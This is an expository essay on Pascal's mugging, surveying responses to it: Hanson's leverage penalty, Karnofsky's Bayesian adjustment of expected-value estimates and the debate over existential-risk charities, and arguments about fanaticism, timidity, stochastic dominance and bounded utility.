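In a comment on the 2007 post, Robin Hanson suggested assuming that states of the world with many victims have a "low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". He thought this more promising than assuming that such states are improbable. On his assumption, a huge population can be as likely as the rest of the evidence suggests, but any particular person is unlikely to have power over it.

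Yudkowsky at first took this for an arbitrary penalty on large numbers of victims. He changed his mind when another commenter, Michael Vassar, said the claim was fairly easy to prove. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence, so somebody else must decide the fate of almost all of them.

*Pascal's Muggle* makes the argument more precise by defining a few people as "solely responsible" for an event if the chain of causes leading to it runs through no more than ten people's decisions. At most ten people can then be solely responsible for any one event. If a person's fate, meaning roughly how well their life goes overall, can be settled on at most ten occasions, then at most 100 people can be solely responsible for settling it.

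A world of a million people contains at most 100 million pairs in which one person is solely responsible for another's fate. Someone who is responsible for 1,000 people accounts for 1,000 of these pairs, so at most 100,000 people, or one in ten, can have that much power. The size of the world cancels out, so in any finite world the chance that a randomly chosen person is responsible for the fate of X people is at most 100/X. The figure of 100 depends on setting both limits at ten, but this choice makes no practical difference when X is a googolplex.

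Hanson also commented on the 2013 post. He said the post had not misrepresented his suggestion, although he did not think he had considered the idea much at the time. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but expected people to come up with new scenarios that would undermine the solution.

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal lacks a reason for any particular rate of decline. The argument supplies one, and that reason would apply even if nobody had ever thought of the mugging.

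The leverage penalty requires the agent to treat itself as a random member of the population before it considers any evidence about its position. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* asked whether bystanders who overhear the mugger, and have no leverage of their own, may believe him while his target may not. The reader imagined bystanders rushing to help and calmer people holding them back, because anyone who interfered would make success 3↑↑↑3 times less likely. The penalty need not lead to this result, which looks absurd. A crowd that happens to be standing next to the one person who controls 3↑↑↑3 lives is in nearly as rare a position as that person, and so should be nearly as sceptical.

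Another reader thought that the penalty might just be a complexity penalty. Pointing to one person among X takes about log₂X bits, and halving the probability for each bit gives 1/X. But the standard complexity penalty uses the shortest description, and "the person the mugger is asking" is very short. A commenter on the 2007 post similarly objected that the hypothesis that the mugger is honest and the agent is the one with the power to decide takes far fewer than 10⁵⁰ bits to describe, however many people he threatens. An agent that uses Solomonoff's method would therefore have to modify it to get Hanson's result.

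### Bargaining the mugger down to a penny

Under the leverage penalty, an agent assigns a probability of about 1/N to being able to affect N people. If N lives are at stake, the expected number of lives saved is therefore about one, whether the mugger offers to save a thousand people or 3↑↑↑3. He gains nothing by naming a larger number, and the agent doesn't need a threshold below which it ignores probabilities.

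Even with the penalty, the expected benefit can still be one life, which is enough to justify paying the mugger. In Yudkowsky's example, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The buyer gives this a probability of exactly 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and the mugger points out that five dollars is a good price for one life. The buyer then asks whether he would save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny, and the mugger agrees. The new promise is 500 times smaller but 500 times more probable, so the buyer still expects to save one life, and pays only a penny.

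The bargaining need not stop at a penny, because under the penalty the buyer can keep reducing the price and the promise together without changing the expected benefit. An agent with this prior would value any stranger's unsupported promise as highly as actually saving a life.

Yudkowsky therefore applies the complexity penalty as well. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the one expected life shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of a life, which isn't worth a penny. The complexity penalty also makes the sum of expected lives converge. With the leverage penalty alone, the possibility of saving 3↑↑↑3 people adds one expected life to the sum, the possibility of saving 3↑↑↑3 + 1 people adds another, and so on forever.

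The series of hypotheses with 4, 16 and 256 lives at stake shows the difference. Each entry gives the expected number of lives that a hypothesis contributes:

| Lives at stake | Complexity penalty only | Leverage penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 256 | 32 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 1 | 1/16 |
| About 4.3 billion | About 134 million | 1 | 1/32 |
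| Total for the whole series | No limit | No limit | 1 |

With both penalties, the expected number of lives from each hypothesis is about equal to its complexity weight, and those weights have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because a prior that includes the leverage penalty has no computable lower bound. When a short program describes an enormous population, the probability of having power over that population falls as fast as the population grows.

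### A reality to match the prior

A penalty on probabilities is a claim about what to believe, so Yudkowsky asks whether any possible reality would make the combined prior correct, or whether the two penalties might contradict each other.

Yudkowsky answers with a picture that draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe receives a share of what he calls "magical reality fluid", and the share halves for every extra bit in the program that describes the universe. Each universe's share is divided among its causal elements, so in a universe with 3↑↑↑3 elements, each gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of the share. An agent with power over such a universe would therefore have only a tiny portion of the fluid, and the total across all universes would be finite. He sees a possible parallel in quantum mechanics, where a fixed total also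 seems to spread across branches of the world.

Yudkowsky's main point is that two theories cannot contradict each other if some possible reality satisfies both. He doesn't claim that this multiverse exists. He chose the name "magical reality fluid" because it is so obviously wrong that he would not mistake his confusion for a solution. He told a reader that the idea still felt unnatural to him, and he called the whole proposal "both recent and weak even by my standards". He changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open" after another reader objected.

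The prior is consistent, but that does not show that anyone should adopt it. One reader argued that probabilities should represent the world as accurately as possible, so an agent should not change them to fix problems in its utility calculations. This is a fair objection to part of Yudkowsky's case, because he defends the penalty partly by arguing that expected utilities would not converge without it. Hanson's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it starts from a fact about how many people can have power over others. But it supports only the leverage penalty, so the complexity penalty needs a separate justification.

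The same arithmetic could be applied to the agent's values instead of its probabilities. In 2007 a commenter named Wei Dai proposed giving each person a weight that falls with the number of bits needed to describe their universe and find them in it. A universe's prior probability would then limit the total value it could contain. Yudkowsky asked whether building a giant arrow in orbit that pointed at him would make his life more valuable, since it would make him easier to find. Dai called this a serious problem, though he noted that the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost the same factor. Applying the weights to probabilities avoids the conclusion that some lives matter less because they are hard to locate.

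### Infinite worlds and small harms

Hanson's argument works only if the world is finite. Suppose that each parent in a family tree decides the fate of their own 1,000 children and nobody else. If the tree is finite, more than 99.9 per cent of its members have no children, so power over 1,000 people is rare. If the tree goes on forever, everybody has that power, even though only one parent decides each person's fate. Yudkowsky replies that if the difficulties arise only with infinity, perhaps the problem is infinity itself. This does little to help an agent that thinks the universe may well be infinite. He also suggests that some other way of dividing the reality fluid might handle infinitely many elements, but he does not specify one.

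The argument also covers only decisions that settle somebody's fate. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* imagined a Matrix Lord who simulates human civilisation over and over. In each run, he offers perhaps one person in a billion a deal. If they pay him five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex runs. Receiving the offer is not very unusual, yet each payment would prevent a googolplex specks.

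The limit of ten decisions per fate does not rule out this story, because a speck of dust decides nobody's fate and any number of earlier people can add specks to the same later lives. A defender could count shares of influence instead of sole responsibility. If there is a limit to how much one person's life can vary, the total influence to share out is also limited, and large shares must again be rare. This replaces the original argument with one that assumes such a limit.

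### When the stakes fall on one being, or on no one

The counting argument counts people. In 2007 a commenter pointed out that the mugger could instead threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. If the agent considers itself a random person who could not have been a pig, the number of pigs does not make its position any less likely. The pigs' suffering still counts in its utility function, so the mugging works again. Another commenter concluded more generally that the penalty fails unless the agent uses the same measure for what matters morally and for who it might have been.

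The mugger can also offer the whole benefit to one person. In Bostrom's version, Pascal himself would get all 10¹⁸ happy days, so a penalty based on the number of people affected does not reduce the offer's expected value. In 2013 a reader put a similar case to Yudkowsky, in which a man on television promises an enormous number of happy years to everyone who sends him five dollars.

Yudkowsky replied that one should count causal elements, which can be moments of thought as well as whole people. A very long life contains a vast number of such moments, and only a few of them can determine all the rest. Pascal should therefore think it very unlikely that today is the one day that decides the next 10¹⁸ days. Another reader was not sure that this reasoning applies to the stages of a single life, because people remember their earlier stages but not their later ones. An agent may be able to tell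 from its memories which stage it is in, and how much this evidence should count against the penalty is a separate question.

Counting moments does not help if the mugger threatens one person with a short but unimaginably intense pain, as the commenter in the discussion of anti-mugging tactics objected. Another commenter raised the related case of a giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and suggested that the agent should then expect to be a figment inside that mind, which would give the penalty something to count. This reply works only if greater value always requires more causal elements. If a single moment can be bad without limit, the number of moments does not limit the stakes. The penalty therefore needs a ceiling on the value of each moment, though total value can still grow with the number of moments.

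Some stakes involve no beings, as when an agent cares about paperclips. Counting causal elements would still work for paperclips, since each is a separate object that something has to cause. But one commenter on the 2007 post proposed that the mugger threaten to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, by the agent's own standards, without saying what they consist of. Another commenter objected that nobody can judge how probable the threat is without knowing what a unit of disutility is, or how there could be so many.

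A third commenter proposed a threat with no number in it. The mugger says that unless the agent pays five dollars, he will cause a harm whose size is twice the loss of the money divided by the probability that he is telling the truth. If that probability is one in a million, the threatened harm is two million times as bad as losing five dollars, so the expected harm of refusing is twice the cost of paying. The expected harm is also twice the cost at any other probability above zero. The leverage penalty does not help against this threat, because the mugger has not mentioned any people, moments or objects for the agent to count.

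## Treating the size of a claim as evidence against it

The leverage penalty lowers a claim's probability because few people can have power over many, whereas stakes-sensitive scepticism lowers it because large claims tend to come from lies, honest mistakes or bad models. These can produce an enormous figure as easily as a modest one, but few people or projects can deliver an enormous result. Stakes-sensitive scepticism applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and needs no new principle.

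### Why larger promises are less credible

The size of a promise can be evidence against it without being strong enough evidence to offset the larger payoff. Suppose a stranger asks for money and promises to bring back more tomorrow. A liar can promise 20,000 livres as readily as 100, because he does not intend to pay. An honest stranger promises only what he can afford, so suppose honest strangers promise 20,000 livres 50 times less often than 100. The odds that the promise is good are then 50 times worse for the larger sum. But that sum is 200 times larger, so if both promises are unlikely to be good, the larger one is still worth about four times as much in expectation.

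In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) compares Bostrom's mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, since the second player again only needs to name the larger number. Bostrom's Pascal goes first when he names one probability for every promise, whatever its size.

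Pascal can avoid the trap by waiting to hear the mugger's promise before assigning it a probability, and letting that probability depend on what is promised. Baumann notes that Pascal had already reasoned this way about sums of money, and that the mugger did not object.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a larger promise of magic is no less likely to be kept, unlike a larger promise of money. The mugger would use the same powers to produce any number of days of life, so Pascal's probability should depend on whether the mugger has those powers, not on how many days he promises.

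A defender of Baumann can reply that even magic may have limits, and that a larger promise is more likely to exceed them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem if Pascal gives any nonzero probability to unlimited magic. Suppose he gives a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ to the mugger being able to keep every promise and doing so. Then his total probability of getting the reward never falls below 1 in 10²⁰, however sceptical he is about every other way of getting it, so a promise of 10²⁴ days is worth at least 10,000 days to him.

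Hiller and Hasan point out that the mugger's request should also make Pascal less inclined to believe him, because someone with vast powers would have little need to beg for a wallet in an alley. Suppose the prior probability of such powers is 1 in 10¹², and that someone with them would be a thousand times less likely to make this request than someone without them. The request then lowers the probability to about 1 in 10¹⁵. The mugger can offset this by promising a thousand times more, unless the request becomes less and less likely, without limit, as the powers increase.

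### Karnofsky's adjustment

Donors face a less fanciful version of the problem when they compare charities using rough estimates. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against donors who multiply a few guesses together and treat the result as the value of a donation. Some of them said that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

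His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. The site BeerAdvocate adjusts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. With the same formula, the first restaurant scores about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

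For charities, Karnofsky used a model that Dario Amodei worked out for him. The agent starts with a normal (bell-shaped) prior for the value of its possible actions, then receives an estimate with a normally distributed error. The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is X with an error of standard deviation s, the adjusted value is X/(1 + s²).

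Karnofsky supposes that the mugger's claim is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so he sets the error equal to X. The adjusted value becomes X/(1 + X²), which peaks when X is 1 and falls as X grows further. The last column below shows what happens if the error instead stays at 10 however large the estimate becomes.

| Estimate X | Adjusted value if the error equals X | Adjusted value if the error is always 10 |
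|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

Both columns use the same sceptical prior, and larger claims become worth less only because Karnofsky also assumes that the error grows with the size of the claim. This assumption is fair for a mugger, who offers no measurement, but less obviously right for a charity whose estimate is large because it works on a large problem.

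Karnofsky thinks that donors who try to be cautious usually don't adjust enough. A donor might assume a 99.99 per cent chance that an estimate is worthless and so multiply the estimate by 0.01 per cent, which reduces an estimate of 1 million to 100. Karnofsky's model reduces the same estimate to about 0.000001, because the normal prior makes a true value of 1 million practically impossible and the estimate is too rough to change that.

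Choosing among many estimates makes the problem worse. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser explains that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. If ten charities are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one whose estimate errs most in its favour. A donor who searches widely for the highest estimate should therefore expect it to be too high.

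Allowing for error does not always favour refusal. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he will misjudge expected utilities. If Pascal finds the next mugger relatively trustworthy, he is probably being too optimistic. An offer that then seems worth 1.5 times its price is really worth about 0.75 times its price, so he should plan to refuse. But if he finds the mugger very untrustworthy, he may be too pessimistic. The mugger will make up for Pascal's low trust by offering 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which by Pascal's present judgement is worth more than 7,500 times the price.

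### How fast the probability must fall

Let p(N) be the agent's probability that it will really receive a payoff of N if it accepts an offer of N. The offer's expected value is N × p(N), so there are three possibilities:

- If p(N) falls faster than 1/N, larger promises are worth less.
- If it falls exactly as fast as 1/N, all promises are worth the same, as they are under the leverage penalty.
- If it falls more slowly than 1/N, larger promises are worth more, and a large enough promise outweighs any price.

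Which of these is true depends on the agent's prior and on how strong the evidence is for claims of different sizes, not on Bayes' theorem alone. Steven Kaas gives a simple example in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a reply to Karnofsky. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets". A donor thinks there is a 49.99 per cent chance that they are worth nothing, a 50 per cent chance that they are worth 1, and a 0.01 per cent chance that they are worth 100. An analysis then puts their value at 100. Such analyses are right half the time and otherwise pick one of the three values at random.

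The analysis is four times as likely to give this answer if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1. Even so, the donor's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54, because a value of 100 was so improbable initially. If the highest possible value were 10,000, with the same prior probability, the same kind of analysis would raise the expected value to about 4.5. It would stay at 0.54 only if the donor thought a value of 10,000 was a hundred times less probable than a value of 100.

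The result also depends on the prior's tail, meaning how probability is spread over very high values. A normal distribution has an extremely thin tail. Kaas notes that in Karnofsky's model, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less probable than a value at the mean. A power law has a much heavier tail, in which multiplying the value by 100 always divides the chance of reaching it by a constant factor. Kaas considers a power law for the number of lives a charity can save with $1 million, with a minimum of 10 lives and an exponent of 1.5. The table compares this power law with two heavier tails.

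| Exponent | Chance of saving at least 1,000 lives | Chance of saving at least 100,000 lives | Lives × chance, at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1, then 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10, then 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 100, then 1,000 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the chance falls faster than the stakes rise, so larger claims start at a disadvantage. For a claim a hundred times larger, the disadvantage is only a factor of ten, which evidence about ten times as strong would offset. With an exponent below 1, the larger claim starts with an advantage. If the estimate's error equals the estimate, as Karnofsky assumed, then under an exponent of 0.5 the adjusted value grows with the square root of the claim. If a mugger promised a hundred times more, his offer would then be worth ten times more, whereas under Karnofsky's normal prior it would be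 worth a hundred times less.

The philosopher Toby Ord, founder of the charity Giving What We Can, raised this problem in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. He agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but thought that neither a normal prior nor a log-normal one (in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) was right for Pascal's mugger. Karnofsky thought these priors were more reasonable here than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them. He later wrote that the crucial question was whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior where it does, and thought that any prior where it does not would have strange implications.

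### The dispute over existential-risk charities

Kaas argues that Karnofsky's adjustment does not show that charities working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) are a poor use of money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI and depends on donations, paid for his essay. Kaas begins with asteroids, which are easier to assess than AI. For AI, he uses an estimate by Anna Salamon, a former MIRI researcher, that research on the risk saves eight expected lives per dollar.

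An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years. If each such impact would cause human extinction, the risk is about one in a million per century, and removing it for a century would save about 10,000 people now alive in expectation. Kaas estimates that the surveys that ruled out an imminent impact of this kind cost roughly $100 million, or about $10,000 per life. International aid could save a life for about $1,000. The surveys would therefore be as cost-effective as aid if humanity's whole future mattered ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, and people who care about future generations often think it matters far more.

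A prior that rules out such results in advance can lead to odd conclusions. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, observed that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones. A normal prior gives odds of tens of thousands to one against a charity being more than four standard deviations above the median, and hundreds of billions to one against seven. Shulman also proposed a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a good chance of a long future, tracking asteroids was immensely cost-effective. But the prior rules out immensely cost-effective charities, so a donor who accepts it must conclude that humanity is probably doomed, without having studied any actual danger.

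Kaas also warns that donors may apply their scepticism twice. If the person who made an estimate already lowered it because high returns are rare, a donor with the same prior should not lower it again. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* favours giving a shaky estimate less weight even if the person who made it tried to include a Bayesian adjustment. A second adjustment is sensible if the first was probably too small, but Bayes' theorem gives no reason for one if the first was correct.

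Karnofsky replied that he had never thought his priors ruled out high estimates. He agreed that Bayesian adjustment does not defeat the case for existential-risk charity in general, but he thought it did defeat the case for a charity that could give no strong argument for its own effectiveness and relied on the claim that even a tiny chance of success would be enough. In a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks.

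He also said that Kaas had misunderstood the prior, which described how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it saves. A donor may overestimate the speculative project but may also underestimate the ordinary one, because helping a person today can lead to further benefits and perhaps a small chance of an enormous one. This makes the prior less extreme, since two actions can both affect the distant future and still be of similar value. It also weakens the case against estimates merely for being large, because the size of the future raises the value of both actions.

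### High stakes and low probability

Yudkowsky complains in *Pascal's Muggle* that people had begun to use "Pascal's Mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not its probability was low. Pascal's original wager, which recommends belief in God for the sake of an infinite reward, fails in his view because the probability is low, not because the reward is large. He thinks people alive now, with most of humanity's possible future still ahead, should expect to find medium-sized chances of affecting very large numbers of people, so they do not need to rely on tiny chances.

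Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) makes a similar point in response to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had criticised the argument that preventing extinction is worthwhile at almost any odds because 10⁵⁴ people might live in the future. He said nobody understands the risks well enough to tell whether a charity lowers them by 1 part in 10¹⁷ or by a vastly smaller amount. The post agrees that such arguments are shaky, but says that people concerned about AI risk don't depend on them and don't use them very often.

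Being more sceptical of claims with higher stakes is compatible with this warning if size is only one piece of evidence among several. The claim that an asteroid could kill everyone has enormous stakes, but astronomers can estimate how often such asteroids hit Earth without relying on anyone's promise. Someone who dismissed the danger because the stakes were high would be ignoring better evidence. But they would be right to distrust a stranger who said, without any observations to support it, that he could stop an asteroid for five dollars.

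A single donation may still have only a tiny chance of making the difference, even if the total effort has a good chance of success. Kaas compares this to political campaigns and medical research, where most individual contributions also change nothing by themselves. The case would be closer to a mugging if the whole effort would almost certainly achieve nothing and the donor gave only because of the size of the prize.

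### Is the required scepticism dogmatic?

Critics call this kind of solution dogmatic when the agent picks a very low prior because it dislikes the consequences of a higher one. If a donor chooses a prior whose tail falls faster than 1/N, the mugging fails. Kaas objects that a probability has to come from a model of the world, so nobody can choose one based on the decisions it produces.

Karnofsky argued from experience. He thought that seeing the results of even a few actions gives a person some idea of how much an action usually achieves, and that many projects had promised enormous value but few had delivered it. This is good evidence for moderate scepticism but much weaker evidence for extreme scepticism. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of enormous success, ten such projects will all fail about 35 per cent of the time, so ten failures are only weak evidence that the 10 per cent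 estimate was wrong. A thousand failures and no successes might justify a probability of around 1 in 1,000 for the next similar claim, but not 1 in 10²⁰.

The next claim may also be of a new kind. Kaas gives the example of someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. They may doubt that the first swan they see in the southern hemisphere will be another colour, but they are not entitled to put the odds against it at a million to one. Similarly, the records of ordinary charities provide little evidence about projects that could affect everyone who will ever live.

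Measurements of power laws do not settle the matter either. Kaas mentions a suggestion that their exponents tend to be near 1. At an exponent of exactly 1, expected value stays constant as the claim grows, so a small error in measuring the exponent could reverse the conclusion.

Karnofsky replied that assigning a tiny probability is not automatically dogmatic. If someone says they will generate a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, the listener must give some numbers a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ or less. Yet when the person announces one of those numbers, the listener quickly believes it, because a liar would have been no more likely to name that number than any other. A mugger's promise is different, because a liar would want to name a huge reward. This is a reason to believe the mugger less than the person announcing the number, but it does not determine how much less for each extra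 zero in the promised reward.

A defender of a prior that falls steeply with the size of a claim might say that every prior rests on something the agent cannot prove. People prefer simple explanations partly because they could not learn from experience without some such preference, and they might likewise need a steep prior to make sensible decisions. The comparison has some force, but many different assumptions would allow an agent to learn, and many rates of decline would let Pascal refuse the mugger, so usefulness does not single out one prior as correct.

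Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident in a prior that falls faster than 1/N and gives the other 1 per cent to one that falls more slowly. At ordinary stakes the first prior largely determines its choices. As the stakes grow, the second contributes more and more of the expected value, and the agent eventually gives in to the mugger. Kaas makes the same point about Hanson's counting argument: an agent that treats doubt about the argument as an ordinary probability can be mugged again. To resist every possible promise, the agent would have to be certain that the steep decline continues beyond the range of claims that people have been able to check. Experience can support a steep decline within that range, but it does not justify certainty about what lies beyond it.

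## Alternatives that need no threshold or penalty

Probability discounting ignores the probability that the mugger is telling the truth, and the other two rules lower it. Other philosophers would keep the probability unchanged. Some would accept the gamble if the prize is large enough, others would limit how much any prize can be worth, and others would let the agent choose either way.

### A chain of good trades

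The main argument for accepting fanaticism is that rejecting it also has implausible consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

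| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | About 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, but a person who makes all of them has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that night. There are three possible responses:

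- Fanaticism (which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness): the last ticket really is better than the first.
- Timidity: at some point the person may refuse a slightly lower chance, however much larger the prize.
- Non-transitive preferences: each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

The problem remains even if a drop of 0.1 per cent seems too large to count as slight, because the devil can use smaller drops and more trades. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the non-transitive response aside and find the other two implausible.

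Probability discounting is a form of timidity, but it stops the trades very late. If an agent uses Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion and compares each ticket with the one before, it would accept about 35,000 trades and then refuse the next, however large the payoff. By then it would be almost certain to die. Penalties on beliefs do not help if the agent knows the devil's odds are accurate.

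Francis points out in *Summary* that refusing a trade is harder to defend when the prizes are other people's lives. Suppose a timid agent thinks that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. A new machine would save 10,000, but one time in a hundred it would malfunction and save only 999. This is surely an improvement. The next machine saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it malfunctions. The agent now has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number, which it did not prefer to the original machine. If its preferences are transitive, it must reject one of the improvements, even though each saves ten times as many people 99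 per cent of the time and at worst one fewer.

### Lives that the choice cannot affect

Another argument for fanaticism uses separability, the principle that things the agent cannot affect, such as lives in a distant galaxy, should not change which option is better. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up either a principle of this kind or stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a chance of turning out at least that well, and for some outcome it has a higher chance.

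Russell gives a simple version of the proof. Suppose an agent can save one person for sure or take a 40 per cent chance of saving four. Other people are at risk in a distant galaxy, and how many of them survive depends on the same chance events:

| People saved | 40% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here, safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Here, gamble | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
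| In the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the gamble | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The gamble gives a 40 per cent chance of saving at least four people in total, while the safe option gives only 20 per cent. It also gives a better chance of saving at least two or at least three. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant, the gamble must also be better when nobody is there. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 people, using a million other possibilities for the galaxy. It works for any sure gain and any probability above zero, so it leads to fanaticism.

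A timid agent could reply that distant lives matter to its choice, but Beckstead and Thomas show how much they would have to matter. Timidity implies that in some case a chance p + q of n lives is at least as good as a chance p of n + N lives, although q is less than a trillionth of p and N is a trillion times n. Now suppose that n lives will exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever the agent does. The agent is then choosing between a chance q of creating n lives and a chance p of creating N. It does not prefer the second option, which offers more than a trillion times the probability of creating a trillion times as many lives.

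Wilkinson's own argument assumes only that known facts about distant lives are irrelevant. He imagines an agent that is unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If the agent rejects fanaticism, there is some long shot it does not prefer to a safe option. But with the right kind of uncertainty about the valley, the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option, so the agent must prefer it. Yet the agent knows that it would no longer prefer the long shot if archaeologists settled the question, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

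Russell objects that these principles also conflict with each other. In the example, a St Petersburg lottery W creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. A worse lottery creates one fewer life in each case, so W stochastically dominates it. Two lotteries, X nearby and Y in a distant galaxy, each have the worse lottery's probabilities, but a coin flip links their outcomes to W's. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y together therefore always create twice as many lives as W. But by separability, having the same outcome of W in both places should be better than X and Y, even though the total is always the same. So if only the number of lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true in general.

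The proof with the 40 per cent gamble avoids this contradiction because it needs separability only for options with finitely many outcomes. Russell allows that this narrower principle may be true, but the obvious reason to accept it is that distant matters are irrelevant, and that reason would also support the full principle.

Wilkinson's argument also relies on the principle that an option is not better now if the agent knows it would not seem better once they learned more. A fanatic must reject either this principle or stochastic dominance. To a fanatic, a game like St Petersburg can be better than every prize it might pay. Suppose there are two independent games of this kind, and one has slightly better prizes. That game is better by stochastic dominance, but once the agent learns which prize it paid, that prize is always worse than a chance to play the other game.

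Therefore, neither argument establishes fanaticism. But the machines and the 40 per cent gamble involve no infinite lotteries, so they remain awkward for anyone who rejects fanaticism.

### Living with fanaticism

Unlike an agent with a threshold, a fanatic never has to treat two almost equally likely prizes completely differently. It also does not need to adopt a prior just to avoid paying muggers. It can still distrust a particular mugger for the reasons Baumann gave, but if the probability it assigns to the mugger's promise does not fall fast enough as the promised reward grows, it has to pay.

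Beckstead and Thomas suggest that intuition may be a poor guide to tiny chances of enormous payoffs. People cannot easily imagine payoffs that large, and they naturally suspect a trick or an error when someone offers them such a chance. Paying might seem reasonable if they really had no such doubts.

They also identify serious problems with fanaticism. A fanatic can construct a game like St Petersburg by choosing prizes that grow fast enough. A fanatic who also accepts that one option is at least as good as another whenever it is sure to turn out at least as well must rank the game above every prize it could yield. This result does not depend on expected utility theory.

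The other problem with fanaticism is that the fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however slim, to any certain finite good. If a large enough finite reward at one-in-a-trillion odds is better than a sure good, an infinite reward at the same odds is better still.

Calculating expected values may also be impossible in practice. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence supports a probability distribution for the future's value that resembles the Pasadena game, which has no well-defined expectation. He proposes extending expected value theory to deal with this. So accepting fanaticism in simple gambles does not by itself give an agent a way to compare its real options.

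### Putting a ceiling on utility

An agent can avoid fanaticism without ignoring any probabilities if its utility has a ceiling. If each further 100 million years of happy life halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, the dying person accepts nine of the devil's trades and refuses the tenth. The ticket then gives a 99.1 per cent chance of a billion years, and a billion years is worth 99.9 per cent of the maximum utility. Multiplying the years by ten again cannot make up for another 0.1 per cent risk.

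A Pascal with the same utilities can refuse Bostrom's mugger. If Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, even an offer of infinitely many happy days is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of Pascal's wallet. But the wallet is worth only one happy day, so a more credible mugger could still get it if Pascal put that chance above about 1 in 50 billion. To get something worth half the maximum utility, the mugger would need a chance better than one in two.

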